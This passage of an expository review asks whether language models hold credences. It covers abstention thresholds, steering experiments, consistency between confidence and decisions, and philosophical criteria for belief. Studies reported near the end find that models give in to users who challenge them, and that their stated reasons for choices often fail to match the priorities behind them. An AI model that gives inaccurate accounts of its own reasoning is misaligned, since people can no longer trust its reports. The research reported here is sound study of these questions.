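| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | 54% |

If a model followed the instruction exactly, the last two columns would be 1 and 80%. Only DeepSeek comes close. For GPT-4o, the fitted threshold in percentage points is 1.80 times its confidence minus 97.6, which is about zero when its confidence is 54%. At that confidence, GPT-4o would abstain about half the time even if told to answer whenever it was more than 0% confident.

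DeepSeek's switch is in nearly the right place but is very gradual. According to its fitted curve, when it was 80% confident it would still abstain about a quarter of the time at a threshold of only 36%. (The researchers sampled DeepSeek's answers with some randomness, while the other models always gave their most probable one.)

Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's results therefore show what the model can do with suitable wording.

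Some of the mismatch may come from measuring confidence as the researchers' corrected probability from Phase 1. If a model relies on some other internal quantity, the fitted weights could be wrong even if the model applies the threshold perfectly. Phase 4 still goes further beyond a fixed relay than the rest of the study, because it shows that confidence and an instruction jointly affect the decision. For most of the models, though, it doesn't show that the two are on the same scale.

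### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

The researchers also showed each model its own answer from Phase 1 and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted accuracy poorly. When one correct and one wrong answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher rating only 53 to 60% of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half. For the corrected probabilities, the figure was 63 to 75%. The ratings still helped to predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for the corrected probabilities.

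A linear probe on Gemma's activations just before it answered in Phase 1 explained 58% of the variation in its corrected probability and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. The activations also predicted whether Gemma would abstain in Phase 2 much better than the two confidence measures did together. Question difficulty, wording, the full set of probabilities for the four answers, and whether the answer was correct did not explain the difference. The researchers don't know what extra information the activations contain.

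A follow-up suggests that a model's confidence may be closer to a decision than to a probability. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested eight models, four of which reason before answering. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that it could later withdraw the answer. It was then shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

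Stated confidence predicted the decision not to answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The corrected probabilities predicted both about equally well. For the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that the corrected probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness no better than chance.

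A signal that triggers a decision will usually predict the decision better than it predicts the truth, because the decision follows from the signal while the truth also depends on other things. Controller A's r perfectly predicts when A stops the machine, but not whether the part is faulty. The part of stated confidence that remains after removing the better estimate of correctness matters for this reason. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, only noise should have remained.

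Kumaran examined Gemma 4 31B's activations immediately after it answered. A probe for the later decision to keep or withdraw the answer ranked a random kept answer above a random withdrawn one 94% of the time. A probe for correctness scored only 66%, and the two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular. Along the decision direction, the answers formed two separate clusters. The smaller cluster contained 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% that the model later withdrew.

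This looks more like a switch that the model has already set than a value on a scale from 0 to 1. The clusters may partly reflect the probe itself, since training a probe to separate two groups tends to push them apart. But if the pattern holds, the model may form a graded estimate of correctness earlier and pass mainly a yes-or-no result to the later decision.

### Steering in one task and measuring in another

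An experiment could separate a change in confidence from a direct push towards abstaining. Researchers would build the steering vector in a task with no abstention option, for example from answers with high and low probability in Phase 1. They would then add the same vector, at the same layer and strength, in several other tasks. The model might state its confidence as a number, bet on its answer, or decide whether to abstain with the options in a different order. (The next section covers a comparison across sixteen kinds of output.)

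If the vector changes a shared degree of confidence, its effects should match across tasks, as with a small change to controller B's r. For example, if the vector raises stated confidence from 60% to 70%, it should also raise by ten percentage points the instructed threshold at which the model starts to abstain. A vector that only discourages abstaining would leave stated confidence at 60%.

Kumaran carried out part of this experiment in Gemma 4 31B. He built one vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low corrected probability. He built both from before the model was told it could abstain, so the probability of the abstention option couldn't affect either vector. The vectors partly overlapped, so he removed the shared part from each and steered the model with what remained. Both remainders changed how often the model later withdrew its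 answers, although steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because withdrawals were already rare.

Kumaran emphasises the vector from stated confidence, but the other vector is better evidence that something like a probability affects abstention. In his analysis, the part of stated confidence that is independent of the corrected probability barely tracks correctness in these models. Steering with it may just change how readily the model answers.

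Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, come closer to the full test. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Olmo and DeepSeek families that write out their reasoning at length. These models often propose an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and check it again. In about 87% of the reasoning texts, the model never proposed a different answer, even though it proposed an answer about eight times on average.

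After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they built a vector from the difference between high and low ratings. They then applied this vector when the model was not giving ratings. Pushing towards low confidence at the end of a proposal raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" by 36 to 42 percentage points, while pushing towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. A vector built to separate final proposals from earlier ones worked about as well.

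By contrast, the vector for final proposals shifted the confidence ratings by only 0.6 to 1.2 points between its two extremes, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence vector. We would expect this asymmetry if one signal feeds both responses. In controller B, for example, changing r affects both stopping and inspections, but forcing the stop contact closed does not affect inspections.

The effects also added up over longer texts. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering after an early proposal, pushing towards high confidence removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens (short pieces of text) on average, with little loss of accuracy. Pushing towards low confidence added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Steering from the beginning shortened the reasoning by 8 to 20%, but it also lowered Olmo's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 80.8% to 75.8%,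 probably because it made the model overconfident in its early steps.

This is the best evidence in this section that one internal direction can influence more than one kind of response. However, the researchers chose the best vector and layer separately for each task, so we can't tell whether the same change would have effects of the right size in both. The direction might also represent a general tendency to speak well of an answer, since in Olmo it promotes words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. Such a tendency could affect both ratings and rechecking without being a probability.

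Cheng and colleagues also caution that models may not normally use the direction as strongly as steering does. In the Qwen and Olmo models, proposals further along the direction were more likely to be final even without steering. The DeepSeek model showed no such relationship, although steering worked there too.

Words alone can also shift these decisions. *Nudgeability* (2026) exposed reasoning models to language that expressed confidence or doubt before they chose whether to answer a problem or delegate it. In 18 experiments with Qwen, Gemma and GLM models, delegation rates under the two kinds of language differed by a median of 20.6 percentage points. But whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided, and the changes were only slightly better targeted than random ones.

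## Can one degree of belief explain many decisions by a language model?

Most of the experiments in the previous section measured one or two kinds of response. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured sixteen. They asked whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict all of them. They used only the models' answers, not their internal states.

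### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases came from three domains, with 500 in each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and had to judge whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

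Three of the sixteen questions asked how probable the fact was. The model answered one with a number, one with a range and one with a phrase such as "Somewhat likely". Another question asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve asked for decisions with instructions about the stakes, which came in three framings at four levels:

| Say yes if the probability is at least | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Points from accepting a bet |
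|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | Win 2 or lose 1 |
| 20% | 4 times | Win 4 or lose 1 |
| 10% | 9 times | Win 9 or lose 1 |
| 5% | 19 times | Win 19 or lose 1 |

The three instructions in each row call for the same decision. If misses count double, the cost-ratio formula from an earlier section gives a threshold of 1/3. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 is worth accepting when 2p > 1 − p, which again means p > 1/3. A model that used one probability in all three framings and maximized its average points would say yes to all three or to none.

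Smolin and Wilder put each question in a separate prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Why the curves may only rise

Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1. Each question has its own curve, which converts z into the probability of each possible response. For a yes-or-no decision, the curve is

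log odds of "yes" = α + β × log(z / (1 − z)), with β above 0.

The two constants determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. Suppose a curve reaches 50% when z is 1/3. If β is 1, the model says yes 33% of the time when z is 0.2 and 67% of the time when z is 0.5. If β is 5, these figures are 3% and 97%, so the model behaves almost as if it had a fixed threshold. For the question that asks for a number, the average answer has to equal z, so z is on the same scale as the model's reports.

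Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If the curves could have any shape, any behaviour would pass the test, because one number could encode all of it. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 2¹³, or 8,192, possible patterns of answers, and we could give each pattern its own small interval of z. If the curves can only rise, and they rise sharply, z passes the thirteen thresholds in a fixed order, so only 14 patterns are possible. For example, a model does not fit if it screens one patient but declines the bet on them, then accepts the bet on another patient but does not screen them.

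This restriction comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They proved that if a person roughly maximises expected utility, their belief must contain whatever information about the unknown fact affects their actions, and a stronger belief must shift them towards actions that are better if the fact is true.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on some cases and used them to predict others. Suppose a model says it would screen a new patient at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%, but not at 33.3%. Its z is then probably between 0.2 and 0.33. An observer can predict that the model will report a probability of about 25%, accept a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, and decline a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1.

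### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder predicted all thirteen decisions from the three probability answers and, in a second version of the test, predicted the probability answers from the decisions. They measured success with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models' chance of saying yes rose slowly and noisily with z, while the strongest models switched from no to yes at a nearly sharp threshold.

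Adding a second hidden number hardly improved the predictions for any model in any domain, and neither did using more flexible rising curves. Different patients are at risk for different reasons, and one number would not be enough if, for example, old age mainly raised the reported probability while high blood pressure mainly led the model to recommend screening. That a second number added so little is therefore some behavioural evidence that the responses depend on how probable the disease is and not on why it is probable.

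In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder replaced the separate curves for the twelve decisions about stakes with a single curve that depends only on how far z is above or below the threshold in the instructions. They fitted this curve on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, so that, for example, they predicted responses to bets without having seen the model respond to any. They did the same with the three domains, and then tried a new framing and a new domain together. For the strongest models, predictions remained accurate in all these tests and explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, predictions were much less accurate than when the observer had seen examples of the same kind.

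This shows much more than a correlation between several responses. A model that judged kidney disease by age alone would rank older patients higher on every question, so one number per patient would describe its answers well. But to respond correctly to a 10% threshold in both medicine and Werewolf, a model has to convert very different evidence to a common scale.

However, the test covers only part of that scale. None of the instructed thresholds is above 33.3%, so a patient with a probability of 0.4 and one with a probability of 0.9 should get the same twelve decisions. The three framings also use the same four thresholds in different words, so they don't test any additional stakes.

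### One ordering without one scale

Smolin and Wilder also estimated the value of z at which each model actually switched to yes, and they show results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra's thresholds were the closest to those in the instructions and hardly depended on the framing, while the weaker models' thresholds varied systematically with it. For example, models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes under an equivalent instruction.

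Suppose a model screens patients under the 33.3% instruction when z is above 0.33, but accepts the matching bet only when z is above 0.6. It would screen a patient with a z of 0.4 but decline the bet. These decisions conflict if we interpret both as based on one probability. Yet the model never accepts the bet on a patient it would not screen, so both decisions follow the same ranking of patients. Someone who knows both thresholds can predict both decisions from z.

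Such a model has one ordering but no single numerical scale. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief, though these need not be probabilities. We could therefore use the model's reports to decide which patients to check first, but we couldn't apply the formula to a report of 40% and expect to predict what the model will do in an unfamiliar kind of decision.

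The thresholds may differ because of how the models value the outcomes rather than because of the belief. A person who dislikes losing might decline a bet that is favourable on average, and Smolin and Wilder take no position on whether the models' caution about bets is irrational. As with the monkey that valued a double portion of juice at less than twice a single one, we can't tell from the choices alone whether the probability is distorted or the outcomes are valued in an unusual way.

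### Confidence that does not match actions

Other studies found large gaps between models' confidence and their actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the confidence of seven models and then observed them in three situations. In the first, the models bet on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, knowing the market's probability. Someone who thinks an event has a 60% chance should bet on it if the market gives it 40%. No model bet in line with its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time.

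GPT-4o and the Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could do the calculation. Learning the market's probability might explain smaller bets, but not bets on the wrong side, because a model that moved from 60% partway towards the market's 40% would still be above 40%.

A distorted scale could explain some of the bets that contradict a model's reported probabilities. Suppose a model reports 30% but acts as if the probability were 50%, and the market price implies 40%. The model will bet on the event although its report implies betting against it. If the distortion is always the same, the model's reports and bets could still reflect the same ranking of events by probability. The models' bets were also consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed how the models were supposed to value money, the direction of the bets stayed largely the same. The bets may therefore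 have followed something stable that the confidence measures did not capture.

The other two situations tested ordering more directly. In one, models could use a search tool if they were unsure of the answer to a trivia question. In the other, a user told them that their answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more, and give in to the user more often, when its confidence is lower. Both patterns generally appeared but were only moderately strong, and some models' use of the search tool was almost unrelated to their confidence.

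These results conflict with the idea that every model's confidence guides all its actions. They don't clearly conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results, because the two studies tested different models, and most of those in the earlier study were from 2024. Consistency was also somewhat higher in models that performed better on the tasks, with an average correlation of 0.51. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models Pal and colleagues tested, was no better than much smaller models at keeping its more confident answers. Giving in to a user may also depend on how much a model defers to people, which has no equivalent in the kidney or Werewolf decisions.

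A measure's calibration was a poor guide to whether it matched the models' behaviour. On average, the confidence that models stated was much better calibrated than confidence calculated from their output probabilities, but it was less consistent with what they did. Pal and colleagues suggest two explanations and think both may be partly right. The measures may miss the confidence that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed confidence that guides all these decisions.

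A similar problem appears when the stakes change. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was informative, but that they kept answering even when wrong answers carried high penalties. They would have done much better if they had answered only when their stated confidence passed a suitable threshold.

Yamin and colleagues found smaller gaps in medical diagnosis. They tested four models or settings, including GPT-5, on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. If a model's reported probability contains all the model's information about a patient, also knowing its decision should not help an observer predict the true diagnosis. In their main statistical test, the decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and condition, so the decisions contained information that the reports left out. Knowing the decision improved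 predictions by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6% for the others.

Smolin and Wilder applied a related test to the number they inferred from all sixteen responses. For capable models, the decisions contained little information about the true answer beyond what that number already provided. For the strongest models, a single report preserved over 90% of the number's performance in predicting other responses, even though the number was inferred from all the available responses. So a report can be a good measure of what a model acts on even if it leaves a little out.

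Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied another kind of mismatch. They had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and then name the attribute that mattered most. They used earlier choices to estimate a weight for each attribute. Suppose drug A is two levels better than drug B on safety, which has a weight of 0.5, and one level worse on efficacy, which has a weight of 0.8. Safety adds 1.0 in favour of A and efficacy subtracts 0.8, so the researchers predict that the model will choose A because of safety.

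The researchers predicted 80.4% of new choices correctly, but the attribute the model named matched the one they calculated only 61% of the time. Picking one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time. The models therefore had stable priorities but often did not report them accurately. This doesn't show a mismatch between confidence and action, because the models never reported how probable anything was.

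| Study | Some of the models | Task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.6 | Judge a fact and make decisions that depend on it | Each response with a prediction from the others |
| Yamin and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 | Diagnose a patient or defer | Reported probability with the decision and the true diagnosis |
| Pal and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bet, search or respond to a challenge | Confidence measured separately with the action |
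| Freedman and Toni | Qwen3-14B, GPT-5-mini | Choose between two described options | Stated reason with the attribute that best explains the choice |

### Probabilities that do not add up

A model could act on probabilities that contradict each other. Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models for probabilities involving pairs of future events (*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, 2024). The probability of A plus the probability of B without A should equal the probability of A or B. The models broke rules like this in much the same way as people do, though larger models did so less.

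Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the underlying probabilities might still be coherent. In one theory of human judgement, people draw a few samples from memory or imagination and combine them with a prior centred on 50%, which pulls their reports towards the middle. Suppose the average report is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the underlying probability. If A has a probability of 0.3, B without A has 0.2, and A or B has 0.5, the average reports will be 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50. The first two add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50, even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The reports still rank the events correctly, so this is another case in which only the scale is distorted.

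Later models are more coherent under some conditions. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities that models gave in different conversations often broke basic rules, for example by failing to add up to 1, but stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. Without reasoning, the models did not update accurately on evidence. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account. Some led to nearly Bayesian updates and others to updates that seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task, which suggests that the models' assumptions about the world were wrong, since exact reasoning from wrong assumptions can give worse results than a good rule of thumb.

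Smolin and Wilder's test would not detect most of these failures. They asked sixteen questions about one fact per case, and never asked, for example, for the probability that the patient had both kidney disease and high blood pressure. Yamin and colleagues checked both kinds of consistency. Suppose a model says that half of patients like this one exercise, and that the probability of disease is 10% for those who do and 40% for those who don't. It should then give this patient a probability of 25%. The models often broke this rule, and the ones whose decisions best matched their reports did not necessarily follow it best.

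### Conditions for a belief inside the model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like and treats all four as matters of degree.

*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about settled facts the model should have learned, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. *Coherence* means that the state follows the rules of logic or probability and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence. *Uniformity* means that the same method can read the state across subjects. *Use* means that the model uses the state to select its output, in the way a person uses a belief.

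They argue that no single condition is enough, and their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't. They tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60% accurate when sentences with "not" were added. The probes had detected a feature that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth itself.

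Herrmann and Levinstein recommend changing an internal state to test whether the model uses it. In their hypothetical example, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, this suggests that the state had guided its advice.

Of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, use is the closest to the criteria for credence-like use. Accuracy is less closely related, because a system can use even a wrong estimate as a probability. They require accuracy partly because it is easy to check whether a model knows the capital of France, but hard to check whether its errors are reasonable given its training data.

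They also doubted that researchers could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, because language models did little besides produce text. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this doubt for the strongest models, whose text includes enough consistent decisions to support a single degree of belief. But these results describe only behaviour, and the four conditions concern a state inside the model.

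### Are the credences literal?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they say that a model is 75% confident. Behaviourists treat a credence as a number derived from someone's consistent choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that helps to cause those choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers generally mean credence in the mentalist sense, since they expect to learn something from a model's confidence about how it processes information.

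They consider it plausible that language models have credences in this sense, but think the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain abilities such as finding a way through a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes that predict whether sentences are true don't settle the matter either, because a probe could predict truth from a model's desires if those desires happened to be stronger for true sentences.

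Even if models have credences, the usual measurements may miss them. One method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the model samples its answer randomly, so the answer may differ each time. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers, but the count depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. If a model gives one of two answers 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, it gives that answer 88% of the time at 0.5. Only the sampling has changed, so these can't both be the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training may be the right one, but they see no established mechanism that would make the count match a credence. A third method uses output probabilities, but these apply to pieces of text, and the same proposition can be expressed in many ways.

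Smolin and Wilder partly answer the objection about random reports. They treat each report as a noisy measurement of z and check it against the other responses. For strong models, a single report measures z well. But z is a number derived from responses, so it is a credence in something like the behaviourist sense. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

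### From one latent number to one internal state

An earlier section described a controller with two circuits that each calculate the probability of a fault from the vibration. This controller would do well on Smolin and Wilder's test because one number would predict all its decisions, even though no single state represented that number. The same could be true of a language model that estimates the risk of kidney disease afresh for each question.

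Some evidence already suggests that the number can change from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The models' decisions and reports were also generally easier to predict from other responses that followed the same reasoning. In the main experiment, however, each of the sixteen answers followed its own reasoning. The inferred z therefore summarises sixteen runs and need not match the model's state in any one of them. In some runs, the model may have written down an estimate and then compared it with the threshold, in which case the probability was in the text itself.

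Putting the patient's profile before the question would make a shared state easier to find. In the kidney prompts, the question came first, so it could affect how the model processed the profile. With the order reversed, a standard transformer would have the same activations for the profile under all sixteen questions, because earlier positions can't receive information from later ones. Researchers could look for z in those activations.

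A probe might calculate z from the patient's profile, so researchers should also test it on different pieces of reasoning about the same patient. Its value should change with the reasoning if it reads the model's current confidence, but stay the same if it relies only on the profile. Even a probe whose value changes could be calculating it from the text of the reasoning.

Changing the state once and then asking all sixteen questions would give the decisive evidence. Suppose z is 0.25 for a patient and researchers shift the state by the amount that should raise z to 0.4. The reported probability should rise to about 40%, and all three decisions with a threshold of 33.3% should change from no to yes. If they lower z to 0.15 instead, the three decisions with a threshold of 20% should change to no, while those at 10% and 5% should stay the same. A vector that only made the model more likely to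 say yes, like the one that may have pushed Gemma towards or away from abstaining, would be unlikely to produce all these changes at the right thresholds. If only the reports changed, the reports and decisions would probably depend on different states.

Researchers could also repeat the engineer's test of whether a controller updates r or recalculates it. Suppose they raise the state from 0.25 to 0.4 and then add a test result that doubles the odds of disease. The model should report about 0.57 if it updates the raised value, but 0.40 if it recalculates the probability from the profile.

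## Why the line between switch and credence is a matter of degree

A language model might pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, when researchers shift the state, the model's reports and bets might change while its response to a new test result stays the same. To say whether such a state works as a switch or as a degree of confidence, we would need a line between the two. That line is hard to find even in the controllers, whose wiring we know completely.

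### Rebuilding controller A as controller B

Suppose an engineer rebuilds controller A in small steps. A stops the machine when r passes 0.5 and does nothing else with r. The engineer first adds a relay that orders an inspection when r passes 0.2. The controller now treats three ranges of r differently instead of two, but both cut-offs are fixed.

The next step is an adjustable threshold for stopping. If a person has to turn a dial whenever the costs change, it is the person who takes account of the stakes, so the engineer gives the controller a table of thresholds for different costs. When running a faulty machine costs c, the right threshold is 10/c. Suppose the table covers costs from 20 to 80 in steps of 20, and the controller uses the nearest entry, or the lower one if there is a tie. The largest error is 0.167, at a cost of 30, where the controller uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of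 0.333. The largest error falls to 0.1 with steps of 10 and to 0.024 with steps of 2.

Replacing the table with a circuit that calculates 10/c is still a change of degree, though it looks more definite. The new controller works at many more costs than the old one, including costs far outside the table, but not at all of them, because real circuits divide accurately only over a limited range of voltages.

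The engineer then connects the second gauge. A crude version adds a fixed amount to r whenever the gauge reads high, which is right for at most two starting values of r. The engineer could improve this version gradually, or could store the logarithm of the odds instead of r. A high reading triples the odds, which adds log 3 to their logarithm, so a fixed increase would be right at every starting value.

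Finally, the engineer connects r to a circuit that orders spare parts. If this circuit has its own fixed cut-off, it is just another relay. If it instead multiplies r by the cost of a delay, it can make good decisions the first time someone offers a spare.

None of these additions is enough by itself to turn a switch into a credence. A second relay only adds another switch, a single relay can have two inputs, and pea roots respond to their circumstances although nobody has found a signal of uncertainty in them. Most of the additions aren't necessary either. The finished controller would still weigh r against the costs in every decision if the engineer removed its second gauge.

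### What still separates the two ends

Philosophers call this kind of argument a *sorites*, from the Greek word for heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. The argument shows that heaps have no sharp boundary, but heaps still exist.

Suppose a controller that works like A has to make four kinds of decision at ten different costs each. Somebody has to find and store 40 cut-offs, and knowing 39 of them guarantees nothing about the last one. A controller that works like B needs only r and the costs to make the same decisions, and someone who has worked out r from a few of them can predict the others.

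*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* separates thermostats from animals in a similar way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we can treat even a thermostat as perceiving that a room is cold and wanting it to be warmer. The essay responds with a *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations. No single chemical explanation covers all these cases, but we can explain them all by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. In a thermostat, the same mechanism closes the switch every time, so saying that it wants warmth does not unify different cases.

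Likewise, the description "B treats r as the probability of a fault" covers stopping, inspections and spares, even if each has its own circuit, while the same description of A covers only a single contact. But an engineer can add such circuits one at a time, and the unity condition does not specify how many are enough.

### Partial invariance and partial transfer

Lippl and colleagues allow a signal to meet both of their criteria for a probabilistic representation to different degrees. A signal can be only partly source-invariant, either because it retains some trace of what caused the uncertainty or because it is invariant to only some causes. For example, a pedestrian's uncertainty about when a car will arrive might produce the same signal in darkness and in fog, but different signals when the distance or the speed is hard to judge. They set no minimum number of sources, but each additional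 source to which the signal is invariant makes it clearer that the signal represents uncertainty, especially if the sources have nothing else in common.

The benefits also come in degrees. Suppose rain, darkness and fog each have five levels. A pedestrian with a separate signal for each may have to learn 125 responses for every new task. If darkness and fog feed into one signal with five levels, the number falls to 25. If all three do, it falls to 5. Because partial invariance is useful, Lippl and colleagues find it plausible that evolution or learning could produce invariance gradually, through small changes.

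Probabilistic transfer also improves gradually, as a system handles more kinds of calculation more accurately. A proposed neural code, the *distributed distributional code*, illustrates how this could happen. Neurons represent a distribution over an unknown quantity x by storing the average values of several functions of x.

Suppose one neuron stores the average of x and another the average of x². If x is equally likely to be 2 or 4, they store 3 and 10. When a new task pays 2x² + x, a later process can calculate the expected payoff immediately, as 2 × 10 + 3 = 23. But the neurons would also store 3 and 10 if x were 1 with probability 0.2 and 3.5 with probability 0.8. The chance that x is above 3.2 is 50% in the first case and 80% in the second, so a later process can't calculate the expected payoff of a bet on whether x is above 3.2 from these two averages alone.

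Neurons that store averages of other functions would distinguish the two cases. The more functions the code includes, the more payoffs it can handle, at least approximately. There is no particular number of neurons at which the code begins to represent probabilities.

### From one uncertain variable to all of them

Systems also differ in how many things they represent uncertainty about. Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021), in *Representations of uncertainty*, use the example of someone looking for their bicycle in a crowded parking station. The person has to decide which way to walk, and the right choice depends on where the bicycle is.

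A *non-probabilistic* system would go straight from what the person sees and remembers to a direction, without calculating how probable each location is. A *task-dependent* system would calculate those probabilities but make only a single best guess about everything else, such as the colour of each bicycle. A *fully Bayesian* system would have a joint distribution over all the unknowns in its generative model, including the colours, the lighting and the positions of the other bicycles. Koblinger and colleagues describe a continuum of *hybrid* systems in between, which represent uncertainty about some of the unknowns.

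Representing more variables helps when the task changes. Once the person is cycling away, the bicycle's location no longer matters, but the exit's location and the path of an approaching car do. A task-dependent system needs a new way of processing what the person sees for each of these tasks, whereas a fully Bayesian system already has the probabilities and only needs to use them differently.

It also helps when new evidence changes the meaning of old evidence. Suppose an object's shading could come from a convex shape lit from above or a concave shape lit from below. If the light is 90% likely to come from above and both shapes were equally likely beforehand, the object is 90% likely to be convex. If the viewer then learns that the light comes from below, this probability should drop to zero. A system that stored only "90% convex" could not make the correction, because it would have no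 record of how the inferred shape depends on the light's direction.

The disadvantage is that a full joint distribution takes many numbers to specify, 1,023 for 10 yes-or-no variables and more than a million for 20. The best design may therefore be a compromise, and Koblinger and colleagues suggest that hybrids could balance performance and efficiency.

They class standard image-recognition networks as task-dependent because these networks learn to represent a posterior only over the image's label, and only in the last hidden layer. The brain is harder to classify, and in 2021 they considered the behavioural evidence insufficient to show that it is fully Bayesian. Koblinger (2024), in *In search of uncertainty*, has since reported that people represent uncertainty about several variables at once. When people stated how sure they were of a pattern's orientation, they also relied on their uncertainty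 about the orientation itself rather than on a stand-in such as contrast.

A system can be far along the range from A to B without being far along this one. For example, a controller could store a separate probability for each of 50 parts and connect each one to its own relay. It would represent far more uncertainty than B does, but it would use each probability like a switch.

### Six questions about five systems

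It therefore seems better to ask several questions about a signal than to place it on a single scale. The table covers six questions about five systems. "Shown" means there is good evidence for the property, and "not shown" means tests have not established it or the system's design rules it out. "Untested" means the experiments described in earlier sections did not address it.

| Question about the signal | Simple thermostat | Pea root | Rat confidence neurons | Small networks that combine cues | Language-model abstention |
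|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do several later processes use it? | Shown | Untested | Shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Do many of its levels make a difference? | Not shown | Untested | Shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Does its effect depend on the stakes or other context? | Not shown | Shown | Untested | Untested | Shown |
| Is it the same whatever caused the uncertainty? | Not shown | Untested | Shown | Not shown | Untested |
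| Does it combine with other evidence? | Not shown | Untested | Untested | Shown | Untested |
| Does it work in a new task without practice? | Not shown | Untested | Untested | Not shown | Not shown |

*The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a thermostat in which two thin strips of different metals, welded together, bend as the temperature changes. The bending trips a switch for the heater at 70°F and another for the air conditioner at 74°F. The strip therefore has two uses, but only three ranges of bending have different effects. Its bending also tracks temperature, not a probability, so the thermostat is only a baseline for the comparison.

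The label "shown" for the pea also needs caution, since a simple growth rule could produce the reversal and the response may not concern uncertainty at all. In the programme for the Vision Sciences Society symposium *The probabilistic nature of vision* (2022), Andrey Chetverikov and Arni Kristjansson distinguish how common different hues are on an object from how probable it is that the object is an orange and not an apple. They point out that plants can respond to the first kind of probability, presumably without inferring what is there.

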